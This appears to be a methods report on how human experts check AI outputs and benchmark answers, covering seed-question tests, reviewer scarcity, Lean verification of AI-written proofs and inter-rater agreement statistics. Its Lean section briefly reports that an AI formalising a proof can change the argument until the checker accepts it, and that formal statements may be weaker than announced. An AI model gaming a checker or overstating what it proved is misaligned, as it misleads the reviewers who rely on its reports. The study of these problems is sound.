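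About a quarter of the sentences were seed questions. The researchers made most of these by inserting an error, such as a wrong citation or a reversed cause and effect, into a sentence from a report. The others were narrow claims the researchers had checked against the cited source. Experts knew there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay, which averaged about $30 an hour.

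Working alone, the experts got 60.8% of the seed questions right, despite reporting high confidence. In three rounds of auditing, they then saw verdicts and explanations from successively stronger AI agents. The researchers told the experts that both they and the agents had made mistakes, but not how good the agents were. The experts kept or changed their labels depending on which explanation had better evidence.

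| Stage | Accuracy on seed questions |
| --- | --- |
| Experts alone | 60.8% |
| After auditing the first agent | 80.4% |
| After auditing the second agent | 85.3% |
| After auditing the third agent | 90.9% |

The experts did more than copy the agents. The first agent was right on about 73% of the seed questions, so the audited labels were better than either the experts' or the agent's alone. Experts switched about 80% of the time when they were wrong and the agent was right, and kept their answer about 83% of the time when they were right and the agent was wrong.

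A second look at the same sentences might also have helped, but it can't explain the first jump. Where both the expert and the agent were wrong, experts corrected none of their mistakes. They needed someone or something to show them evidence they had missed. So the main weakness of auditing is that it doesn't help with errors the expert and the agent share. This makes audited labels, like copied ones, less suitable for testing similar models.

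The seed questions were also unlike the rest of the work, since 120 of the 143 in the test set contained a planted error, while only 27% of the other sentences were unsupported. Someone who called every seed question unsupported would have scored 84%. The 60.8% therefore mostly reflects experts missing planted errors, and their accuracy on ordinary sentences could be quite different.

### What a low score means

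The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, which virology experts wrote and reviewed. For a related test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave biologists questions tailored to their specialties. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a score of 31% beat the median biologist. An AI model called Beam scored 61%, though the comparison is rough because the biologists answered only their own subsets.

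These biologists' low score may partly reflect the choice of questions, because people who write hard questions often look for ones that most specialists can't answer. Biologists in a laboratory can also repeat an experiment or ask a colleague, so the score doesn't mean that they are wrong about two-thirds of their work.

Faulty reference answers could also lower the scores, but they probably don't fully explain them. A biologist who always knew the truth would score 31% only if 69% of the reference answers were wrong. Even in FrontierMath, 42% of the problems had errors.

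The experts' low first score was probably due to their own oversights, not to bad seed questions. About a month after the audits, Huang and colleagues showed the experts the reference answers and the reasoning behind them, and the experts agreed with 99.3% of the seed answers. People tend to accept answers they are shown, but these experts also saw how the researchers had made each question, so they could check the inserted error for themselves.

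### Using credentials and tests together

Even a genuine credential is weak evidence of how carefully someone will check a particular answer. But credentials are easy for a study's readers to look up, and they are harder to cram for than a short qualification test. A contractor can memorise leaked test answers in an evening, whereas a chemistry PhD takes years and covers far more material.

Testing experts on questions with known answers measures their judgement more directly than checking their credentials, and it also catches experts who are tired, careless or out of date. But somebody has to know the answers already, and these are scarcest where experts are most needed. Tests also cover only what their writers thought to ask, and experts who recognise the test questions may share them.

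Researchers have several ways to get seed questions in difficult fields. Burgman and colleagues used results not yet published, while Hemming and colleagues asked about future measurements and waited for the data. Inserting errors into sound text, as in DeepFact, takes less specialist knowledge because the researcher only has to confirm that the change made the text wrong. But an expert who is good at spotting planted errors may still miss the mistakes AI systems make on their own.

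A sensible process uses credentials to find people who have studied the right subject, then tests them. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates Russian-speaking language models, gave prospective annotators an exam. When a score differed from the reference answer, a supervisor from the field read the annotator's comments to see how serious the discrepancy was. This gives a good expert a chance to show that the reference answer is wrong. After hiring, the researcher can keep hiding seed questions among the real tasks to detect any decline in accuracy.

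Researchers should score experts separately on each subject for which they have enough seed questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's approach to panels of AI models and found the clearest benefit when a model was reliable in some subjects but not in others. A chemist could easily be uneven in the same way, excellent on synthesis but weak on spectra.

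When seed questions are scarce, a credential can serve as a starting estimate. Suppose that chemists with a relevant PhD have been right 80% of the time in past projects, and the researcher gives this record the same weight as 20 seed questions. A new chemist then gets 12 out of 20 right. The combined estimate is (16 + 12)/40, or 70%, which allows for the possibility that the chemist was unlucky. If the chemist is still at 60% after 180 seed questions, the estimate falls to 62%, and the PhD has little effect on it.

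The researcher still needs specialists to write and check the test. Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two people who know the field review each set of seed questions. In a speciality with only three available experts, this would leave one person to take the test.

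## Finding reviewers in fields with few specialists

A set of hard questions can cover subjects that only a few people in the world know well enough to check. Many people have chemistry PhDs, but a polymer chemist may know little about phthalocyanines. A good reviewer needs domain match, meaning their speciality closely fits the item they are judging.

### Domain match

The unit distance problem shows how closely a reviewer's specialty has to match the work under review. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*, and in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, contains a shorter version of the proof and comments from each of its nine authors.

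The unit distance problem belongs to discrete geometry, but the model solved it with algebraic number theory. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who works in combinatorics, wrote that he lacked the background in number theory to assess the disproof in detail. OpenAI had asked Daniel Litt to check it. Litt had little experience with the problem but knew about infinite class field towers, the number-theoretic construction that the proof relies on.

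A recruiter who chose reviewers by the subject of the question would have hired geometers. Finding someone like Litt requires looking at the answer first, so a project can't choose all its reviewers in advance. Assessing whether an answer is correct and whether it is interesting can also require different people. Litt was soon convinced that the proof was correct, but left others to comment on how interesting it was. Noga Alon, who works in combinatorics, could say that practically everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

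Poorly matched reviewers miss errors that a specialist would notice. They also reject correct answers that conflict with a textbook rule, because they don't know the exceptions. As an invented example of how both kinds of mistake add up, suppose that 100 of a dataset's 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and that two reviewers with the same degree each check all 1,000.

| | Well-matched reviewer | Poorly matched reviewer |
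| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers rejected | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Correct answers rejected | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 60 of 825 (7.3%) |

The second reviewer removes more than three correct answers for every wrong one. Many of those correct answers will be the unusual cases that made the questions hard, so the dataset gets easier. The dataset also keeps three times as many wrong answers as it would with the well-matched reviewer.

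### How quickly a small field runs out

Suppose 200 people in the world are qualified to judge questions in some speciality. Some work for the developer, have published with the question's author or compete with the author for grants. If 60% have no such conflicts, 120 remain. If 10% of those are willing to do the work, the researcher has 12 reviewers.

Each item needs three reviewers, two to check it independently and a third in case they disagree. If all three review every item, 100 questions require 300 reviews, or 25 per person in a pool of 12. At two hours a review, that is 50 hours each, which is a lot to ask of someone with a full-time job. The researcher may also need some of the same people to write the questions or the seed questions that test the other reviewers.

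Relaxing the conflict rules doesn't help much. If 80% of the 200 counted as free of conflicts, the pool would grow from 12 to 16. Doubling the share who are willing to review would instead grow it from 12 to 24. A researcher therefore usually gains more by offering better pay, authorship or flexible deadlines.

Even a specialist who cares about a problem may not have time to read a solution. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a partial result on a problem in quantum information theory, and he always meant to return to it. OpenAI's model later solved the problem, and Yuen received the write-up. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says he had been too busy to look at it but presumed it was correct, partly because there was said to be a computer-checked version.

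Others refuse on principle. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that a group of professional mathematicians urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. The Fields medallist Terence Tao reposted the group's statement. If many people in a small field agree with it, the share willing to review could easily fall from 10% to 5%, leaving six reviewers.

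### What thorough checking costs

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions. The table shows the cost of checking a dataset that size at $100 an hour, about the average rate Mercor advertises.

| Checking plan | Expert hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One five-minute review per question | 208 | about $21,000 |
| One two-hour review per question | 5,000 | $500,000 |
| Three two-hour reviews per question | 15,000 | $1.5 million |
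| Five minutes on every question, then three two-hour reviews of the quarter that look doubtful | 3,958 | about $396,000 |

The most thorough plan costs 72 times as much as the cheapest. In five minutes, a specialist can judge whether a question is clear and its answer plausible, but can't redo a long derivation. Even two hours is too short for some questions, since the research tasks in FrontierScience take a scientist at least three to five hours.

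The last plan looks like a good compromise, but it depends on the first reviewer flagging the right questions. A wrong answer that looks right will pass the five-minute check and never get a longer one. The researcher can estimate how often this happens by also sending a random sample of the questions that passed for full review.

The supply of specialists may be a tighter limit than money. If nobody gives more than 50 hours, 15,000 hours of work requires at least 300 reviewers. If the work is spread evenly over 100 specialities, each needs at least three reviewers, not counting replacements for any who drop out.

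### Which occupations have benchmarks

Experts have reviewed AI outputs much more in some fields than in others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with a US government list of 923 occupations and their tasks. It counts a task as covered if a language model matched at least five benchmark prompts to it, and an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks is. By this standard, the benchmarks cover 208 occupations, but only 924 of 18,797 tasks.

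| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Mercor sells expert-made data to AI developers, so it benefits if they believe there are large gaps to fill. It also included its own benchmarks among the 29. Its selection rules make coverage look lower than it is, because they exclude benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved and those that only test question answering. This leaves out medicine's many question-and-answer datasets. Mercor acknowledges that any incomplete list understates coverage and calls the results provisional.

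A field that the benchmarks barely cover may still have plenty of experts. The benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, though both jobs employ many people. Benchmark builders have concentrated on occupations with large total wages. In a neglected occupation, a researcher may find many qualified people but no rubrics to adapt and nobody who has graded AI outputs before. In a tiny field like phthalocyanine chemistry, the experts themselves are scarce, and a bigger budget can't quickly produce more.

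### When the specialists know one another

In a field of 200 people, most reviewers will have met the person whose answer they are judging. Removing the name may not help, because they can recognise a colleague's favourite method. A reviewer may go easy on a friend, or on someone who will soon review the reviewer's own grant application, and may be too harsh on a rival.

Misconceptions shared by reviewers who had the same teacher can do more damage than the reviewers' individual accuracy would suggest. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same wrong answer only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. But suppose they had the same teacher, and half of each reviewer's misses come from something the teacher got wrong. All three will miss those answers, which are 10% of all wrong answers. Each reviewer is as accurate as before,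 but a wrong answer is now about 12 times as likely to get past all three.

A researcher can reduce this risk by asking prospective reviewers to name their supervisors and co-authors, then choosing three from different groups. The third may have to come from a neighbouring field and so be less well matched to the domain. This is often worthwhile if the first two are well matched, because an outsider will at least ask them to justify what they take for granted. Reviewers should also record their verdicts before they talk to one another.

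The best-matched reviewers often have the greatest personal stake in the result. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture draws on work by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. They would be obvious people to check that part, but they also have an interest in how much credit they get.

### How experts checked AI mathematics in 2026

The shortage is most extreme for AI-written mathematics, because a model can produce proofs faster than the few people who understand them can read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). If three specialists each spent a week on every manuscript, checking them all would take more than 40 person-years.

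Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. One had a sign error that broke its argument, and the other two relied on a construction that failed for the same reason. Reviewers who read only the two dependent papers might have found nothing wrong, so reviewers need to know which results an answer relies on and whether anyone has checked them. 金融界 reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, partly to repair proofs and correct statements.

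The unit distance disproof got far more attention than any of these manuscripts could. The new construction has *n* points and at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs at unit distance, where ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the mathematicians' version. To have even twice as many such pairs as points, a set would need about 2^(10³⁷) points, so somebody had to follow the proof because nobody could test the claim by drawing points and counting.

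Besides approving the model's proof, Alon and colleagues worked out the argument again, simplified it and made it somewhat more general. The model had used many prime numbers at one step, and Will Sawin saw that one was enough. Someone can approve a proof without understanding it but could hardly simplify it that way, so the rewritten version is stronger evidence that the proof is correct than nine signatures would be. It is also easier for others to check.

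Two features made this case unusually easy. The complete argument takes only a few pages for a reader who knows graduate-level number theory. Victor Wang, one of the nine, thought people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer argument. The problem was also famous, which helps attract distinguished reviewers. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warned that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

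OpenAI chose Litt and solicited the paper by the nine mathematicians, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Ideally, someone other than the developer would choose the reviewers. But the mathematicians published a complete proof, so readers don't have to rely on their word.

OpenAI asked five physicists and mathematicians to review its proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exists as a mathematical object. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) contains their verdict. A computer had already checked the proof, so the reviewers concentrated on "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

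The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the object it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the construction relies on.

### What remains after a computer checks the proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly use Lean for this. Once Lean has accepted a proof, no expert has to search it for a sign error, but an expert still has to work out what the proof establishes. None of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had a Lean version.

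The formal statement can differ from the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Zero is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would eventually notice this mistake because they couldn't prove the statement. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof, as OpenAI's first Yang–Mills theorem did.

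Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code never states the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a hurried reader could easily assume that the computer had checked the conjecture.

Even checking the statement can take a long time. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To understand what the code states, an expert has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. The post argues that the best evidence for the definitions is that the proof works. This is good evidence that the definitions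 don't leave a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false, but much weaker evidence that they don't let in too many groups, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

Experts may also lack a computer powerful enough to run the check. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can machine-check a Lean proof. But when Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

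A correct formal theorem doesn't guarantee that the written proof beside it is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written one. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a researcher who plans to use the written proof as a reference answer can't rely on the Lean check, because it doesn't cover that proof.

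Experts also have to decide what is new and who deserves credit. Wood noted that OpenAI's unit distance paper did not properly cite a history of closely related ideas. Colleagues would assume that a human author who did this hadn't known about the earlier work, but a model has in some sense read all of it. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) describes a similar dispute from August, in which the mathematician Fournier-Facio argues that OpenAI now takes part in research and should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI replied that it does. Lean can't settle such disputes, and the people who know the earlier work best are often the ones who wrote it.

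### Making a small pool go further

The simplest remedy is to hire specialists from a neighbouring field and give them the relevant papers. Wood and another of the nine, Arul Shankar, had never heard of the unit distance problem before they saw the solution, but they knew the number theory. In DeepFact, experts corrected many of their mistakes once an AI agent showed them evidence. If a neighbouring field has 1,000 people and the same proportions are available, it adds 60 reviewers to the original 12. These reviewers will need more time for each item, and sources only help with knowledge that someone has written down. For example, a chemist who has never made a phthalocyanine may not know that a published procedure rarely works.

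AI can do some of the checking. OpenAI's model formalised the company's 166-page paper in 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from a rule of thumb that formalising a page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours, and guesses that a research page takes 20 times as long. At that rate, people would need 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's paper, which would cost more than $13 million at $100 an hour. The estimate is very rough, but even a tenth of that cost would be unaffordable for most projects.

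Authors can now do this before they ask anyone to review their work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. A dataset owner could require a formal proof with every mathematics question and have reviewers check only the statement. Few other fields have anything like Lean. In the rest, a model can flag suspicious answers, as one did in the audit of FrontierMath, but it may reproduce the misconception that led to the error. Reviewers may also read less carefully if they think a computer has already done the checking, as Yuen's reaction suggests.

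Splitting an item into parts lets more people help. The organisers of a project to formalise the prime number theorem drew up a "blueprint" of every statement in the proof and how the statements depend on one another. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes how software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend could then each take on one goal. This works well in Lean because the software also checks that the parts fit together.

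In chemistry or medicine, a person has to do that. A spectroscopist and a synthetic chemist could each check their own part of the phthalocyanine answer and both miss that the two parts contradict each other. Even if each of ten reviewers is right about their part 95% of the time, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. Splitting the review is therefore most useful when one well-matched specialist can spend an hour at the end reading the whole answer.

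Some items will still have no qualified reviewer, and it is most honest to mark them as unresolved. HLE-Verified, a rechecked version of Humanity's Last Exam, keeps its unresolved questions in a separate set. When the Yang–Mills committee released the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November, it marked each item as unassessed and listed any known problems. The committee plans to recruit more experts, but Douglas and colleagues say they can't promise to review everything other researchers send them.

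Marking items this way takes little effort, and readers can still work out how much the gaps matter. If 10% of a dataset is unresolved and a model gets 60% of the rest right, its score on the whole set must lie between 54% and 64%. Deleting those questions without disclosing it would give a single score of 60%, but would also remove most of the questions from the smallest fields. Researchers should report how many items are unresolved in each speciality.

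## Why experts disagree and how it is measured

Even two well-matched reviewers with no conflicts of interest can reach opposite verdicts on the same answer. One of them may have made a mistake, or the question may have no single right answer. Statistics can show how much experts disagree, but to find out why, researchers have to look at the items and ask the experts.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two experts give the same label:

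*p*ₒ = number of matching labels / number of items

Raw agreement can look impressive when nearly all the answers are correct, because two experts who approve almost everything will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each expert kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

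Suppose two chemists check the same 200 answers, and each calls 90% of them correct.

| | Second chemist: correct | Second chemist: wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First chemist: correct | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| First chemist: wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They agree on 170 answers, or 85%. By chance, both would say "correct" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "wrong" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only about 0.17.

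The chemists would have agreed on 82% of the answers by chance, so they could exceed chance by at most 18 points, and they exceeded it by three. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because researchers hire chemists mainly to find wrong answers, and the second chemist rejected only five of the 20 answers that the first rejected. But kappa also depends on the mix of labels. If each chemist had called half the answers correct and they had still agreed on 85%, kappa would have been 0.70.

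*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs for an abnormality that would rule out breeding. They agreed on 88% of the dogs, but kappa was 0.18 because most dogs passed. When the researchers altered the data so that about half the dogs passed and agreement stayed at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77.

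One remedy is to report agreement separately for each label. Agreement on "wrong" is twice the number of answers both experts reject, divided by the total number of rejections the two make. The chemists' agreement is 25% on "wrong" and 92% on "correct". The vets' agreement was 22% on failing a dog and 94% on passing one.

Krippendorff's alpha covers more situations, including panels of any size, missing labels, and rating scales on which 2 and 4 are further apart than 3 and 4:

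α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. For the two chemists these are 0.15 and 0.18, so alpha is also 0.17. By convention, researchers want an alpha of at least 0.67 and preferably 0.80. A negative alpha means that labels for the same item differ more than randomly drawn labels do.

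For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. When experts score AI responses, it is the share of the variation in scores due to real differences between the responses. It falls when graders are erratic, but also when all the responses are about equally good.

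The intraclass correlation has two main versions, "consistency" and "absolute agreement". If one grader always scores exactly one point lower than another, consistency is 1 but absolute agreement is lower. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both when graders differ in strictness.

None of these statistics measures accuracy, since experts who share a misconception also agree.

### Four causes of disagreement

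A slip is a mistake that the expert would correct on a second look, such as misreading a minus sign. Slips can make experts disagree with themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with borderline abnormalities, their second diagnosis matched their first only 53% of the time, though some pathologists may have been undecided rather than making slips.

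Other disagreements come from ambiguous items. If a question about a drug dose doesn't give the patient's age, one doctor may picture an adult and another a child, and each may be right about the patient they have in mind. Asking 20 more doctors would only show how many picture each patient, while stating the age in the question solves the problem.

Experts may also lack the knowledge to judge an item, which can produce false agreement as well as disagreement. For *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with degrees and teaching experience to rate teaching videos in four subjects. One biology video wrongly placed DNA copying in an early stage of cell division, when it happens before division starts. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. An AI judge caught the error, and one cell biologist would have been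 more useful for this video than the 12 general raters.

Finally, experts who know the same facts and read the question the same way may still disagree because they hold different professional standards. One lawyer might fail a memo for omitting a remote risk that another would deliberately leave out.

| Cause | Clearer instructions | Discussion | More raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | Help little | Usually settles it in minutes | Help, because others rarely make the same slip |
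| Ambiguous item | Help if they supply the missing detail | Reveals the ambiguity, but someone must still fix the item | Only show how many people read it each way |
| Missing knowledge | Help little | Helps if someone knows the answer or has a source | Help only if a newcomer has the knowledge |
| Different professional standards | Work if they impose one standard | Explains the difference, but may not remove it | Only show how common each standard is |

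Adding raters greatly reduces errors from slips. If three experts each slip independently on 10% of items, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8%. But a researcher who sees only the labels can't tell whether slips are causing the disagreement. Asking experts for a one-sentence reason with each label takes little time and makes the causes much easier to separate.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

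Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement among psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, for a total of 360 responses.

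Three certified psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going over the rating scales, practising on examples and discussing their differences. Each then rated all 360 responses alone, without knowing which model had written them. They scored eight factors on five-point scales, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and "boundaries" (how clearly a response states the AI's limits).

The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, all well below 0.40, the usual minimum. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores makes them more reliable, but the correlations for the averages were still only 0.22 to 0.56. Alpha was negative for four of the eight factors and lowest for boundaries, at −0.20.

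The psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 on self-harm, compared with 0.46 on ADHD. Jafari and colleagues emphasise suicide and self-harm, although the deviation was also 0.60 on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

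The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that would not. Expert B worried that a safe but cold response would make the person close the chat and not try again. Expert C stressed that a response could suit one culture and be completely wrong for another.

Experts A and C differed most over boundaries. C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A gave a high score if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C therefore gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while A's scores averaged 3.8. If A gives a response 4 and C gives it 2, the average is 3, a score that neither of them gave. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging erases coherent clinical approaches.

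### Could adjudication have helped?

In adjudication, another expert or a discussion settles the disagreement. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have worked here. The psychiatrists had already trained together, and more discussion might have produced conformity instead of better judgement. Each also held a considered view, and adjudication would have meant that someone had to abandon theirs. And adjudication presupposes a correct answer, but Expert B remarked that "there's no blood test for a good response".

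These are reasonable concerns, but the researchers never tried adjudication, in which the psychiatrists would have reconsidered disputed responses in light of one another's reasons. A training session can't settle disputes that only appear once people start rating.

A more specific rubric might have removed much of the dispute over boundaries. It could have had separate questions for whether the response says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. A and C would probably have answered both the same way. They would still have disagreed about whether the reminder is essential, but a developer could settle that with a single policy instead of 360 separate judgments.

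It is also unclear how much of the disagreement came from differences in strictness. The main results give only the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation. If C ranked responses much as A did but scored them lower, the consistency version would be higher, and the researchers could correct for C's strictness. The negative alpha doesn't rule this out. If A had given every response a 4 and C had given every one a 2, alpha would be close to −1 even though neither had rated any response above another.

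Jafari and colleagues also point out that when A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, so the 96% figure adds little.

The paper first states that 5 is the best score on every factor, but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. C gave the highest harm scores, averaging above 4.7. If high scores mean more harm, C was the strictest on harm as well as on boundaries, as the researchers argue. If 5 is the best score, C thought the responses were less harmful than A and B did, and does not seem consistently strict. Either way, scores so close to the top of the scale leave little variation between responses, which lowers the intraclass correlation just as a high share of correct answers lowers kappa.

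Only one of the three raters represents each clinical approach, so the study can't separate the approach from that person's habits. No one rated the same response twice, so it's unclear how many differences were careless mistakes. The raters were interviewed after scoring, and may have given principled reasons for scores they chose on instinct. Jafari and colleagues present their result as proof that such disagreement can occur, and ask others to repeat the study with more experts.

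A follow-up study could test adjudication directly by having two separate panels of psychiatrists discuss the 50 most disputed responses and reach a verdict on each. If the panels mostly agreed, that would show that adjudication produces stable verdicts, whereas frequent contradictions would show that the verdict depends on which psychiatrists were on the panel.

### What 60,000 medical judgements show

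HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well AI models handle conversations about health. It drew on 262 doctors in 26 specialities, far more than the three psychiatrists. It also breaks quality into narrower questions. Doctors marked whether responses met 34 "consensus criteria", on matters such as referring emergencies and asking for missing context.

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 of the doctors. Each case paired one response with one criterion, and the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of the judgements were "met", two judgements drawn at random would differ about 35% of the time. Pairs of doctors judging the same case differed about 22% of the time, which gives an alpha of roughly 0.38. That is higher than the alpha for any factor the psychiatrists rated, but still low by convention.

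Borgohain and Mariathas also report 55% to 75% agreement between doctors, which seems inconsistent with a split on only 22.5% of cases. The range probably comes from a score that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, which lowers the result because doctors agree less often about failures.

Unlike the psychiatrists, the doctors didn't divide into strict and lenient graders. Differences in general leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Narrow yes-or-no criteria may reduce the influence of a grader's overall outlook, which is another reason to think a different rubric would have changed the psychiatrists' results.

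Missing information mattered more than medical uncertainty. A separate group process had classified the conversations, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared the categories:

| Type of conversation | Cases on which doctors split |
| --- | --- |
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Doctors can probably agree that a response should admit uncertainty when the medical evidence is unclear. They find it harder to agree on advice for a patient whose symptoms they have to guess. But the distinction between unclear evidence and missing patient details explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding the missing details would prevent some disputes but not most.

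Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that doctors agreed more within their own specialities. This was a weak test, because they had to infer each anonymous doctor's speciality from the cases that doctor had graded. OpenAI could have allowed a much better test by publishing each doctor's speciality alongside their code.

### When instructions work and when they don't

*NewsBench* (2026), by Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, gives better evidence about which disagreements instructions can resolve. The benchmark tests AI answers about politics and current events. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals set the standards, and other specialists applied them. When two specialists disagreed on a test item, a senior expert made the final decision.

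Better guidelines raised alpha for classifying sources from 0.74 to 0.82. A new group of specialists, who had not helped develop the guidelines, reached 0.83. Even on political neutrality, where professional standards differ, specialists who followed a flowchart reached 0.72. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could dispute their rules. The specialists could hold different views of neutrality and still agree by applying the same definition. A more specific rubric might have produced this kind of agreement among the psychiatrists.

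Instructions worked less well for checking factual claims. Alpha was 0.47 while the team was developing the task and 0.39 on the final test. The specialists were supposed to mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and to mark ambiguous claims true. They mostly disagreed about how strictly to apply this rule. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and specialists could reasonably differ on whether the evidence supported "most".

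The specialists' agreement was better than an alpha of 0.39 makes it sound. About a fifth of the test claims were false, and if the specialists also called a fifth of them false, this alpha corresponds to raw agreement of about 80%.

The errors the specialists accepted are more worrying. Senior fact-checkers later reviewed more than 200 claims that the specialists had marked true but an AI judge had flagged as false. In 60% of these, the AI was right or the claim had a real problem. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

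The 60% figure is the share of faulty claims among the accepted claims that the AI had picked out as suspicious, not among all accepted claims. Some of those faulty claims weren't expert errors, since the instructions were to mark ambiguous claims true. But a project that reviews only the items experts disagree on will miss the errors they all accept. It should also review a random sample of the items they agree on, along with any that a model flags.

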